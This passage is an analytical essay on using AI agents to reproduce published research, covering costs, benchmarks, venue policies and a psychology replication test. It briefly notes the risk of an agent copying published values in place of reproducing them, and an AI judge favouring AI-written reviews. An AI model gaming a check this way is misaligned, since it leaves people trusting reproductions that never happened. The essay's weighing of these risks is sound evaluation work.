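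*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that authors do the packaging themselves and publish a package for agents in place of the usual narrative. It would contain the scientific argument, code with full specifications, a record of abandoned approaches, and the raw output behind each claim. In tests on PaperBench and another benchmark, this format raised the share of successful reproductions from 57.4% to 64.4%. If each attempt cost the same, the cost per success would fall by about 11%. The gain is modest, and the record of abandoned approaches may turn out to be more valuable because it would make unsuccessful experiments harder to hide.

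### The case for routine checking, and what stands in the way

Pielke argues that the time and money needed to check published research have fallen sharply. In his view, a well-written paper works as a detailed prompt because it states the question, the data, the methods and the results. An agent can turn that into code, compare the numbers, and help trace any difference to its source. He adds that few researchers check other people's work because they get little credit for it and sometimes meet hostility, but that many more might if it took an afternoon instead of several months.

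Pielke also cites a Harvard working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington, which compared 134 pairs of AI and human reviews of manuscripts. An AI judge preferred the AI review every time, but this is weak evidence because models tend to favour their own kind of writing. Stronger evidence comes from former journal editors, who preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases without knowing which was which. Pielke acknowledges that reviewing is not replication, but suggests that replication should suit AI better because many replication questions have numerical answers.

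The cost figures support Pielke's view that attempting a replication is cheap. They are less encouraging about the cost of reaching a verdict, because someone still has to explain any number that fails to match, and the only randomised evidence so far shows a twofold gain in speed. Pielke's replication of his hurricane study went smoothly, but he had co-written the original and knew which differences were harmless. He says expert judgement remains essential.

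Expensive experiments are a more obvious obstacle. At $2 per H100-hour, RECLAIM's cap of 96 hours keeps the GPU cost of any run below about $200. Repeating an experiment that took 10,000 hours would cost $20,000. A conference could follow RECLAIM and test only a cheaper supporting experiment, but the large one that probably attracted readers would remain unchecked.

Agents cannot re-run some papers, however much is spent on checking. Of the 200 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues checked by hand, 15 needed a paid or closed service. The organisers of IJCAI, a major AI conference, note in their 2026 guidance that authors may be unable to share data that is proprietary or hard to anonymise. They also mention results that depend on particular hardware, such as how fast a program runs. A rule that rejected every paper an agent could not re-run would exclude this work even if it was sound.

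In the psychology test, Claude's median run cost about 50% more without the original code, and a person would also need longer to investigate the extra failures. Requiring authors to release code wherever they can would probably lower the cost of checking more than any likely fall in model prices.

False accusations would also limit how far a conference could automate its decisions. A conference that published claims like the one withdrawn from the ICML challenge would soon lose its authors' cooperation. If authors tuned their work to pass a known checker, the conference would pay for checks that catch nothing.

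Papers that are cheap to generate are a further problem because their submitters don't pay for the human time spent checking them. Someone could generate 100 papers for about $1,200. If the checker flagged half of them, the conference would spend $1,200 on running the checker and $6,000 on human time. A submission fee would shift some of that cost to submitters, but it would also fall on honest authors with little money. Checking a random quarter of the papers instead would cost about a quarter as much.

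### What journals, conferences and laboratories require

Few venues seem to require an automated re-run. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible* (2026), most journals and conferences rely on reproducibility statements or checklists, which do not guarantee that anyone independent has run the experiments. Some conferences check code, usually through a human committee or a reproduction challenge. The paper proposes that journals verify code after publication and record in each article's metadata who verified it.

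Time has been one reason for caution about routine checking. IJCAI's organisers warn that some programs are so large that checking or even running them is often infeasible within the review period. Agents reduce this problem for small experiments, such as the psychology analyses, which typically took them less than 20 minutes. Time is still a problem when an experiment occupies a cluster for weeks or an expert needs days to assess a flagged issue.

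The clearest examples of agents in an official role are the STAI-X 2026 conference, a small one where people reviewed the agent's complaints, and the *Journal of Agent Research*, which publishes only work by agents. Salunkhe and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that researchers there increasingly have agents run experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust. As they describe them, neither report mentions a rule that an agent must repeat a result before publication.

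*Psychological Science* is a more realistic model for an ordinary journal, because it already has people check whether results reproduce. Replacing those people with either agent from the psychology test would have meant failing to reproduce more than a quarter of the results in papers that had passed, even with the authors' code. If the journal had instead used an agent for a first pass, people would have had to check only the results it failed to reproduce, provided that the agent could not copy the published values.
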